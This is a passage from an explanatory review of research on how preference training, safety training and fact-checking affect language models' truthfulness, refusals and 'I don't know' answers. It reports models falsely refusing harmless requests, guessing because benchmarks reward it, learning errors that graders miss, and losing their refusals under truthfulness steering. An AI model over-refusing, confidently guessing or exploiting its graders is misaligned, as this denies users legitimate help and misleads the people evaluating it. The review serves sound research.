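Meta also measured false refusals, in which the model turns down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. The model falsely refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. False refusals were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that the researchers chose because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. Training on more safety data increased false refusals on both sets.

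### Truthfulness after training on Anthropic's data

These figures don't measure whether the answers the models did give were true. Bai and colleagues tested their models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. RLHF improved the scores of large models, and the improvement grew with size, up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers think the instructions about honesty contributed to this. But TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, was the only one of their general language benchmarks on which their larger models didn't improve.

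Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, got the opposite result on TruthfulQA with smaller models. They used Llama 7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers from about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, then trained one copy with RLHF and another with DPO. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by an average of 25%, mostly during the imitation stage.

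The paper doesn't specify whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points, but its other results suggest that it is relative. For example, the error rate on a test of recognizing immoral actions fell from 56.8% to an average of 39.3%. The paper calls this a 31% improvement, which is correct only as a relative change. A relative figure also fits a caption that describes truthfulness as decreasing "slightly". A relative fall of 25% would take a model from, say, 40% accuracy to 30%.

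Model size may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends, but Anthropic's results are evidence against that for truthfulness. The same kind of data helped large models, while RLHF often made small ones worse at other tasks.

The imitation stage could be another reason, because Bai and colleagues didn't have one. A preferred answer may be only the less bad of two, but imitation still teaches a model to copy it. Li and colleagues make this argument about toxic language, having found that 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitation therefore taught the models some toxicity, and the comparisons then taught them to avoid it. The same could happen with false claims, though raters would have rejected fewer of them if they didn't check facts.

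The benchmark also has weaknesses. The model had to repeat the correct option from a list of four or five, and got no credit for declining. If training made a model more evasive, it might lose points for not choosing an option, even if it knew as much as before. Before training, the smallest model failed to repeat any of the options 8% of the time.

Some questions are also easy to answer without knowing the facts. One asks whether more people are alive today than have died, and three of its four options say in different words that the living outnumber the dead. Since only one option can be right, a careful reader can choose the fourth. In the paper's sample answer, the model gives the number of the correct option but the text of a wrong one, so it is hard to tell what the model would have told a user.

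Even if truthfulness did fall, the safety labels may not have been the cause. Li and colleagues trained models on general helpfulness and harmlessness data together, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two. They also estimated how much each training example had influenced the results. In the largest Pythia model, a few examples seemed to account for most of imitation's effect on truthfulness. Removing such examples might be a simple remedy, but they didn't retrain the models to test this.

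### Refusing and not knowing

Whether a model should refuse a request depends on what someone could do with a correct answer, but it should abstain when it doesn't know the answer. An assistant that knew everything would still need to refuse some requests, though it would never need to abstain. The question about the heating value of coke is harmless, so the only good reason not to answer it is not knowing the answer.

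Raters can judge a safety refusal more easily than an "I don't know." They can often tell from the prompt whether a request is dangerous, but they can't tell whether the model could give the correct figure for coke. When Meta counted Llama 2's false refusals, it left out replies stating that a task was beyond the model's abilities or that a question concerned events after its training data ended.

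The two kinds of reply also seem to have different internal causes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Features are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. The paper found that the model declines factual questions by default. Features that lead to a reply such as "I can't answer" are active unless something suppresses them, as features for familiar names do.

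Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test using a made-up name, Michael Batkin. The model normally declined to say who he was, but when the researchers activated its features for a known answer, it claimed that he played chess.

This mechanism can also fail without interference. A model may recognize a name but lack the fact the user wants. If recognition suppresses the default anyway, the model is likely to make up an answer. The coke question carries a similar risk because coke is a familiar fuel, but its heating value in a particular unit is not a familiar number.

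Lindsey and colleagues found a general feature for harmful requests that seems to form during fine-tuning from features for particular kinds of harm. The reply "I can't answer that" may therefore sound the same whether an unfamiliar name or a dangerous request triggered it. However, these are case studies of one model, and they don't show what happens to abstention when a developer trains for more refusals.

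*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2025) found similar features for known and unknown names in another model. Strengthening these features could make the model decline questions about things it knew or invent facts about things it didn't. The researchers found the features in the version without chat training, but they also controlled when the chat version declined. This suggests that chat training used a signal the model already had. It also supports Schulman's view that a model has some internal sense of what it knows, although recognizing a name is only part of that.

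A more direct test suggests that refusal and truthfulness do interact. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B with two existing methods for making a model more truthful by adjusting its internal activity while it answers. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. With a third method, mild adjustments had little effect on either result, while strong ones greatly improved truthfulness and severely weakened refusals.

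The researchers traced this to the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some of the heads that contributed to false answers also contributed to refusals, so suppressing them affected both.

But a trade-off can be avoided despite the overlap. Mahmoud and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions while blocking changes to its refusal features. It then gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 0.8% before fine-tuning and 9.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its TruthfulQA score rose slightly. In the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, factual accuracy also changed independently of refusals, since the warm models made more factual errors but refused harmful requests about as often as before.

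These tests measured correct answers and refusals of harmful requests. They don't show whether a model that learns to refuse more often also becomes more likely to admit ignorance about harmless subjects. Bai and colleagues' preference model gives some reason for doubt. It was trained on many harmlessness comparisons but still scored the false account of the election higher than "I don't know".

Training a model to abstain for one kind of knowledge gap doesn't always carry over to another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on things the model associates with the subject from those that have little to do with the subject. In one run, the researchers trained a model to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unrelated false answers and to answer 1,000 others. It then declined only 28% of new questions where its false answers drew on real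 associations. Training on questions of that kind instead worked little better. The model declined 33% of new ones, and 23.5% of new questions that led to unrelated false answers.

The paper attributes this to differences in how the model internally represents the two kinds of question. A wrong answer of 28.0 for coke could easily belong to the harder kind, since the model may have picked up the number from real facts about fuels. If learning to say "I don't know" transfers this poorly between factual questions, training a model to turn down dangerous requests probably isn't an effective way to teach it to say "I don't know".

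### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5 so that the reward depends on what an answer contains. Earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. For example, o3 gave detailed technical information when a user asked for it in neutral language, but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

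*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in the same direction, from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. In OpenAI's version, the supervised stage teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt is

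$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ is a safety score and $h$ is a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or suggesting something safer.

With invented scores, a bare refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a clear reason and a useful alternative might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. A complete but clearly dangerous answer gets 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Unlike Meta's rule for marked prompts, this formula always gives the more helpful of two equally safe answers a higher reward.

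OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also o3 with GPT-5. The second comparison is closer to what users experienced, but o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides safety training. For part of the evaluation, three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's safety policy or know which model had written which answer.

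| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: new method | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different safety training | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures don't add up to 100% because people could also declare a tie. An AI grader gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts. In the first comparison, helpfulness improved most on prompts with harmful intent, where safe answers gained more than one point on a four-point scale. This is partly because OpenAI defined the scale so that a bare refusal automatically got the lowest score.

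In that same comparison, however, the new method made slightly more safety errors on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The errors that remained tended to be less serious. On biology prompts with a potential for serious harm, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

None of these results measures factual accuracy. The safety score reflects whether an answer follows OpenAI's content policy, which a false answer can still do. For example, the policy allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves use. An overview that was half wrong could still earn a high reward if the helpfulness model didn't detect the errors.

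Replacing bare refusals with fuller answers also gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 declines to give technical details about setting off fireworks but refers the user to two fire-safety standards by number. This answer is more useful than "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" if the standards exist and cover the subject. A bare refusal contains no such references to check, so a developer who makes this change should check the new answers for false claims as well as for danger.

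### Harm labels that depend on the rater

All of these methods need a person or a written policy to define harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a settled opinion. People often answer survey questions about which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever details catch their attention. The researchers expect raters to do the same when judging whether an answer is harmful or appropriate.

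The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would probably change some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%. But they also found that the inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction.

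A reversed label can change what a model learns to refuse. For example, if raters mark a harmless medical question as dangerous, the model may learn to evade it even when it could answer correctly.

Ghafouri and colleagues think that raters' preferences are probably more stable when one answer is clearly better than the other. That may make factual comparisons more reliable than judgments of harm, at least when the rater can recognize the error. But a rater who consistently prefers the same false answer would still pass the consistency filter.

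## Putting accuracy into the ratings: sources, separate scores and corrected labels

A rater who doesn't know the heating value of coke can't tell which figure to reward, no matter how clearly the guidelines require accuracy. Developers have tried to address this by showing raters evidence, having them score correctness separately from other qualities, and using an automatic fact-checker to correct or replace their choices. These methods can reduce errors, but they make training depend on other sources that may be wrong, such as a web page or another language model.

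### Answers with quotes

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind model called GopherCite to back up its answers with evidence. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and shows the model text from the pages it finds. The model writes an answer and then quotes a passage from one of those pages. While the model is quoting, the software only lets it copy text exactly, so it can't make the passage up.

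Raters compared two answers at a time, each with its quote. They marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were not to mark an answer as supported if they needed any other information or knew that the answer was false. When only one answer passed both tests, raters were to prefer it. Otherwise they could go by other qualities, such as helpfulness, natural English and how little they had to read.

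This made the raters' job much easier. They weren't supposed to use Google, and the instructions told them to assume that Wikipedia was always correct, so they only had to read the quote. For the coke question, they would check that the quote gave 24.8 million British thermal units and that the figure was for a short ton. A rater who overlooked the type of ton might still accept about 27.8 million, the correct figure for a long ton, which is 12% heavier.

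The researchers tested potential raters on this same task and kept those who agreed with the researchers' own judgments at least 85% of the time. In the first round, 24 of 100 people passed. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT had tested agreement on sensitive passages and overall quality, which is a less direct test of whether a rater can judge a factual claim.

The raters seem to have read the quotes. They judged that 83.5% of correct reference answers passed both tests when the evidence was the right paragraph from Wikipedia, but only 19.1% when it was the first sentence of the article and 3.5% when it was a random sentence.

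Menick and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 of its own answers that had passed both tests. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons, most of them from raters, giving it the same question, answer and quote that raters saw. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many answers to the same question. The table shows how many of the final answers were both plausible and supported.

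| Version | Short factual questions | Requests for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The two test sets contained 115 and 121 questions, so these figures have a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. Picking the best answer helped more than reinforcement learning, but it requires generating up to 64 answers for every question.

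GopherCite always tries to answer, but the researchers could make it reply "I don't know" by setting a minimum score from the reward model, without changing its training. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations passed both tests. For every 100 factual questions, that is about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 if it answers everything, so the threshold removes about 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. It works better for explanations, where it removes about 11 good answers and 19 bad ones.

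### Supported but false

On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but other raters, who had reference answers, judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher model scored 21.2% on that second measure, so learning to quote brought almost no improvement. The share of answers that were truthful, whether or not they were informative, fell from 31.0% to 22.4%, perhaps because GopherCite gave an informative reply to nearly every question and the original model didn't.

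GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and it quoted the company's slogan as evidence. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotes are real and in a sense support the answers.

The raters' comments suggest they knew both answers were false, so under the instructions they should have rejected them, but the data hadn't covered cases like these. Menick and colleagues also blame the format. There may be no page stating that Red Bull can't make wings grow, so a model that has to quote a source has no evidence for the true answer. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%.

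Many ordinary claims have the same problem. A short quote can't show, for example, that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A quote can also come from a study that others have failed to replicate, and a rater who sees only the quote can't tell. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, reliable or not. If one of them wrongly gave 28.0 for coke, a quote from it would fully support the wrong answer.

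OpenAI's earlier system put more emphasis on the quality of sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to browse the web and collect quotes for paragraph-length answers, and told raters that references should be trustworthy. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the largest model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. That is far better than GopherCite's result, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the instructions about sources.

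WebGPT also sometimes relied on bad pages. One of its answers claimed that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. They also note that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so people may too readily believe the errors that remain.

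DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (Glaese et al., 2022) used evidence from web searches and a list of rules, and raters judged separately whether it followed each rule. The evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. Like GopherCite's main results, this figure measures whether the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

### A separate score for correctness

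WebGPT's raters could record other judgments besides their overall choice, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the choice, so the model had to infer how much accuracy had contributed to it.

For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) collected separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 200 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored 37,120 answers one at a time, from 0 to 4 on each quality. The raters first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. The researchers found scoring answers individually easier to scale up than comparing them, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of answers.

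The guidelines define a correct answer as one with "no hallucinations, no mistakes" that also covers everything the prompt asks for. The second condition makes the score hard to interpret, because an answer can score low without containing anything false. In one example for raters, the task is to summarize a text about blue light in two sentences. The sample answer only repeats the text's first sentence, which contains no false information. It gets a 1 for correctness, or "mostly incorrect", presumably because it leaves so much out.

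An honest "I don't know" to the coke question would probably get a 0 for the same reason, since the guidelines reserve that score for tasks the model hasn't attempted and answers that are entirely wrong. A plain "28.0" would also get a 0 if the rater knew it was wrong, but the guidelines don't tell raters to look anything up. Many of the prompts came with a text to summarize or extract information from, so raters could check those answers against the text. They couldn't do that for an answer the model gave from memory.

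Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with overall helpfulness, compared with 0.63 for coherence, 0.26 for verbosity and 0.24 for complexity. Correctness alone explained 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of its unrounded correlation), and adding the other three scores raised this only to 73.0%.

This could mean that raters care about accuracy above all, but they may also assume that an answer they find helpful is correct. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of this when raters reported more factual errors in answers that were merely off topic. The definition of correctness also includes completeness, which makes an answer more helpful whether or not raters notice its errors. Separating these explanations would take an independent check of the facts, because both scores come from the raters themselves.

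### From scores to training

Wang and colleagues used a method called SteerLM, which keeps the scores separate instead of combining them into a single reward. They first trained a small model to predict the scores and used it to label a set of existing conversations. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B to write each answer given the prompt and the answer's scores. When they used the finished model, they asked it for answers with a 4 on all five qualities.

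The table shows some of their results on the conversation test MT-Bench and on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figure is the share of probability the model gives to the true options in a multiple-choice version of the test.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.29 | 49.3% |
| RLHF with Anthropic's preference data | 7.21 | 50.4% |
| SteerLM, all scores | 7.54 | 56.1% |
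| SteerLM without correctness | 6.92 | 54.7% |
| SteerLM without helpfulness | 7.17 | 57.5% |
| SteerLM without verbosity | 7.07 | 52.2% |

SteerLM did better than RLHF on both tests and needed about a fifth of the computing time. Removing the helpfulness score raised the TruthfulQA result slightly, and the researchers suggest that training for helpfulness alone may make models less correct.

It is less clear whether the correctness score made the model more truthful. Leaving it out lowered the TruthfulQA result by 1.4 points, while leaving out verbosity lowered it by 4.0 and leaving out coherence or complexity lowered it by more than 2. If the correctness labels carried most of the information about truth, removing them should have lowered the result the most. The researchers ran each automatic test only once per model, so some of these differences may be noise.

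Asking the model for an answer with a correctness score of 4 doesn't give it a fact it never learned. If the answers that scored 4 in training contained many precise figures, the model might produce a precise figure whether or not it is correct.

A developer who wants a single reward can take a weighted sum of the scores. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (2024) kept the same five qualities, and the company's reward models can combine the predicted scores in this way. The weights determine how much good style can make up for a false claim. Suppose a tidy but false answer of 28.0 scores 0 for correctness and 4 for coherence, while an untidy but correct answer of 24.8 scores 4 and 2. With equal weights, the correct answer wins by 6 to 4, but the false one wins if coherence has more than twice the weight of correctness.

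GopherCite's raters followed a stricter rule, under which an answer that passed both tests always beat one that didn't, whatever its style. With separate scores, a developer can choose between these approaches after collecting the data and change the weights without hiring the raters again. But neither approach helps if raters don't notice that 28.0 is wrong and give it a 4 for correctness.

### Swapping pairs when the false answer won

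In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) correct existing preferences that reward falsehoods. Their method, F-DPO, is a variant of DPO. They began with about 80,000 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public collection with preferences from people and AI judges. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer 0 if it was factual and 1 if it was hallucinated.

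The method subtracts the label of the preferred answer from the label of the rejected one:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{rejected}} - h_{\text{preferred}}$$

If the result is −1, the preferred answer is labelled false and the rejected one true, so the method swaps them. If the result is 1, the preferred answer is already the true one, and if it is 0, both answers have the same label. In either case, the method keeps the original preference. After swapping, no pair trains the model to prefer an answer labelled false to one labelled true.

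Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where

$$m = \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

As in ordinary DPO, $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The margin, $\lambda$, is new and applies only to pairs with one true and one false answer. The researchers recommend setting it to 100.

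In the pair where a hurried rater chose a tidy 28.0 over an untidy 24.8, the label is 1 for 28.0 and 0 for 24.8, so $\Delta h$ is −1 and the answers are swapped. This makes 24.8 the preferred answer and changes $\Delta h$ to 1. At the start of training, $m$ is 0. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a common choice for DPO, the loss is 10.0, compared with 0.69 without the margin.

The effect on training is smaller than you might expect from those numbers, because the strength of each update depends on the slope of the loss. At the start, the margin only doubles that strength, but the difference grows later. By the time $m$ has reached 30, an ordinary DPO update would have about 5% of its maximum strength, because DPO treats the pair as nearly learned. An F-DPO update would still have almost full strength, and wouldn't fall to half until $m$ reached 100. If the researchers used a similar $\beta$, this would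 explain why margins of 50 and 100 gave much the same results, since both keep the slope close to its maximum.

For training, the researchers also had a language model rewrite correct answers to contain two or three subtle errors. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs of answers: 20,000 with one true and one false, 15,000 with both true and 10,000 with both false.

### Results on seven models

The table shows the hallucination rate, which the researchers define as the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy. The first three columns of figures are for prompts that the researchers held back from their own dataset. The last two are for AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions.

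| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
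| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the researchers' own prompts, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, although Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it had before this training.

The gains mostly disappear on AlpacaEval, where Qwen3-8B, which improved by 34 points on the first set, got slightly worse. Most of the models already had rates below 5%, which left little room for improvement, and Qwen3-8B's change amounts to about 10 answers. Still, the large reductions on the first set may depend on prompts that resemble the training data. The best evidence that the method works elsewhere comes from multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

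Chaduvula and colleagues also tested swapping without the margin, which lowered the hallucination rate by 2 to 6 points compared with ordinary DPO in all five models they tried. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it fell from 8.0% to 3.6%. Few experiments come closer to showing what mistaken preferences do to a trained model, because the two runs use the same loss and differ only in the direction of some preferences. The dataset breakdown covers only the pairs after swapping, so it isn't clear how many of the reversed preferences came from people.

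The margin alone helped more than swapping alone in four of the five models. In Gemma-2-9B, the margin alone made hardly any difference, and swapping alone did slightly better than both together.

### When the checker is wrong

F-DPO needs only one label for each answer and no separate reward model. Qwen2.5-14B still reached a hallucination rate of 5.0% when trained on a quarter of the data. But GPT-4o-mini's judgement now determines which answer is preferred in every pair with one answer labelled true and one labelled false.

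If the labeler has the wrong figure for coke, it may mark 28.0 as true and 24.8 as false. The method then keeps the hurried rater's choice of 28.0 and adds the margin, which trains the model toward the false answer more strongly than ordinary DPO would. If a careful rater chose 24.8, the method reverses the choice and also adds the margin. This is most likely to happen with obscure facts, where raters also need the most help.

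Under its instructions, GPT-4o-mini must also label an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. An "I don't know" could easily get that label. If a rater preferred that answer to a false 28.0 that GPT-4o-mini accepted, F-DPO would swap the pair and train the model to guess.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished models, with more lenient instructions. A model might therefore score well by learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts, including its mistakes. The researchers compared its grades with human ones on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8. This is reassuring, but GPT-4o-mini and the model it graded could still share some errors.

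Some of the factuality grades don't seem to be about facts. The model trained with ordinary DPO went along with a request to help break an agency's encryption, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality, mainly because the answer promoted illegal and unethical behaviour. The F-DPO model refused and got a 9. Part of the measured improvement could therefore come from refusing harmful requests more often, though two hand-picked examples can't show how much.

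F-DPO didn't make the models much less helpful. On the researchers' own prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated all seven models more helpful after F-DPO. AlpacaEval scores barely changed, except that Llama-3.2-1B gained 0.3 points and Qwen3-8B lost 0.2.

### Ranking answers by their facts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues built preference data without human raters. They had a model write several answers to the same prompt, broke each answer into claims, and scored the claims automatically. They then paired the answers for DPO, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The resulting 7-billion-parameter models had a factual error rate 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than Meta's own chat version of Llama 2.

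One version of the method checked claims against Wikipedia, so it can't assess claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The other used the model's own confidence, measured by asking about the same fact many times and seeing how often the answers agreed. This version works for any subject without a reference, but if the model reliably answers 28.0, the method will count 28.0 as well supported even if it is wrong.

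F-DPO keeps the original preference when both answers are true, so the model still learns about style and usefulness. Tian and colleagues' ranking measures only accuracy, so it can favour answers that say very little. FLAME dealt with this by combining factuality pairs with ordinary ones.

Both answers in Tian and colleagues' pairs come from the model itself, so they are less likely to contain facts it has never learned. Gekhman and colleagues found such facts harmful in fine-tuning. F-DPO, by contrast, takes its answers from an existing collection, so swapping the labels on a pair to favour a true answer may still train the model to state something it doesn't know.

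### Checking facts during reinforcement learning

With DPO, the fact-checker can check every answer before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new answers that need checking. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that VeriScore, a checker that extracts claims and searches the web for evidence, can take several minutes for one answer. At three minutes each, checking 10,000 answers one after another would take about three weeks. Running many checks at once shortens the wait, but the developer still has to pay for every search.

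*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids live searches. It prepares a checklist of facts in advance, based on what the original model knows and can express correctly, and trains a separate model to judge whether claims are true. The reward combines two measures that the paper defines as

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant true facts in the answer}}{\text{all relevant true facts}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{true claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

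The checklist and the trained judge only approximate these ideals. Suppose there are 10 relevant facts. An answer with 3 claims, all true and relevant, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3. An answer with 12 claims, 9 of them true and relevant, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9. A reward for precision alone favours the short answer. A reward that adds the two scores with equal weight favours the longer one, by 1.65 to 1.30, even though it contains three false claims.

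Basing the checklist on the original model's knowledge fits the evidence on fine-tuning, because the reward encourages the model to state facts it already has. The checklist therefore gives no credit for facts the original model didn't know. Because the truthfulness judge is a trained model, the assistant can learn to make the kinds of false claims the judge misses, just as RLHF can teach a model to make errors that raters miss.

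*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards accurate reasoning as well as correct answers. Its questions, such as how much coke would give as much heat as a ton of some other fuel, take several facts to answer. One part of the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. For the other, a language model checks each sentence of the reasoning against a set of evidence. If two wrong heating values cancelled out, the final answer could be right, and only the second check would catch the errors. Scoring every sentence also gives the model being trained more to learn from than a single score for the final answer.

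This method needs questions with known answers and supporting evidence, which are much easier to find for a quiz than for the requests people usually make. It also tests whether the evidence implies a sentence, which isn't quite the same as whether the sentence is true. A correct heating value could fail the check if the evidence left it out, and the incorrect value of 28.0 would pass if the evidence contained the same mistake.

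## Credit for saying "I don't know"

A fact-checker can identify false answers, but the developer still has to decide how much credit to give an honest "I don't know". If it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, guessing can only raise a model's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models are scored this way, and that hallucinations persist because developers build models to do well on these tests.

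Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, uses his own birthday as an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in autumn.

### Why guessing pays

Under the first section's incentive model, any guess is worthwhile on a test that counts only correct answers. If the answer is a day of the year, a random guess has an expected score of 1/365, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

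In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer 60 without guessing. The first declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses and gets 4 of them right, so it scores 64 points and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where an AI judge grades answers from 1 to 10, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. AI judges on some of the other tests may also accept wrong answers as correct, which further increases the advantage of guessing.

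The paper also explains why a model produces plausible false dates in the first place. Before fine-tuning, a model learns to match the probabilities of statements in its training text. You could use such a model to sort statements into valid and invalid by accepting those it considers probable enough. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{rate of invalid output} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

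so a model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will also produce invalid ones. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions before fine-tuning. The number of facts that appear once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the text has left out altogether.

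This result applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, and after fine-tuning they may no longer match. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore blame the grading for hallucinations that remain after fine-tuning.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

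$$p - (1-p)L$$

if it answers. This is above 0 when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering pay only when $p$ is above a chosen threshold $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

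At the 75% threshold, a model with an 80% chance of giving the correct heating value of coke would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. With a 60% chance, it would average −0.6 points, so declining would score better.

Giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. The incentive model for human ratings is equivalent to this when raters catch every false answer and a non-answer earns $t$. If the grader misses errors, the penalty has to be larger. A grader who catches only 30% of wrong answers, and gives full credit to the wrong answers they miss, would have to subtract about 12 points for each one caught to keep the threshold at 75%. The rule therefore suits tests with an answer key much better than ratings by people who don't have time to check.

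Many school exams have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues suggest two changes to how AI tests have usually applied them. They want each question to state the penalty, so a model can adjust how often it guesses. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses the right amount for one test will guess too much or too little for another. They also want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if ten others reward guessing.

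### Objections to the argument

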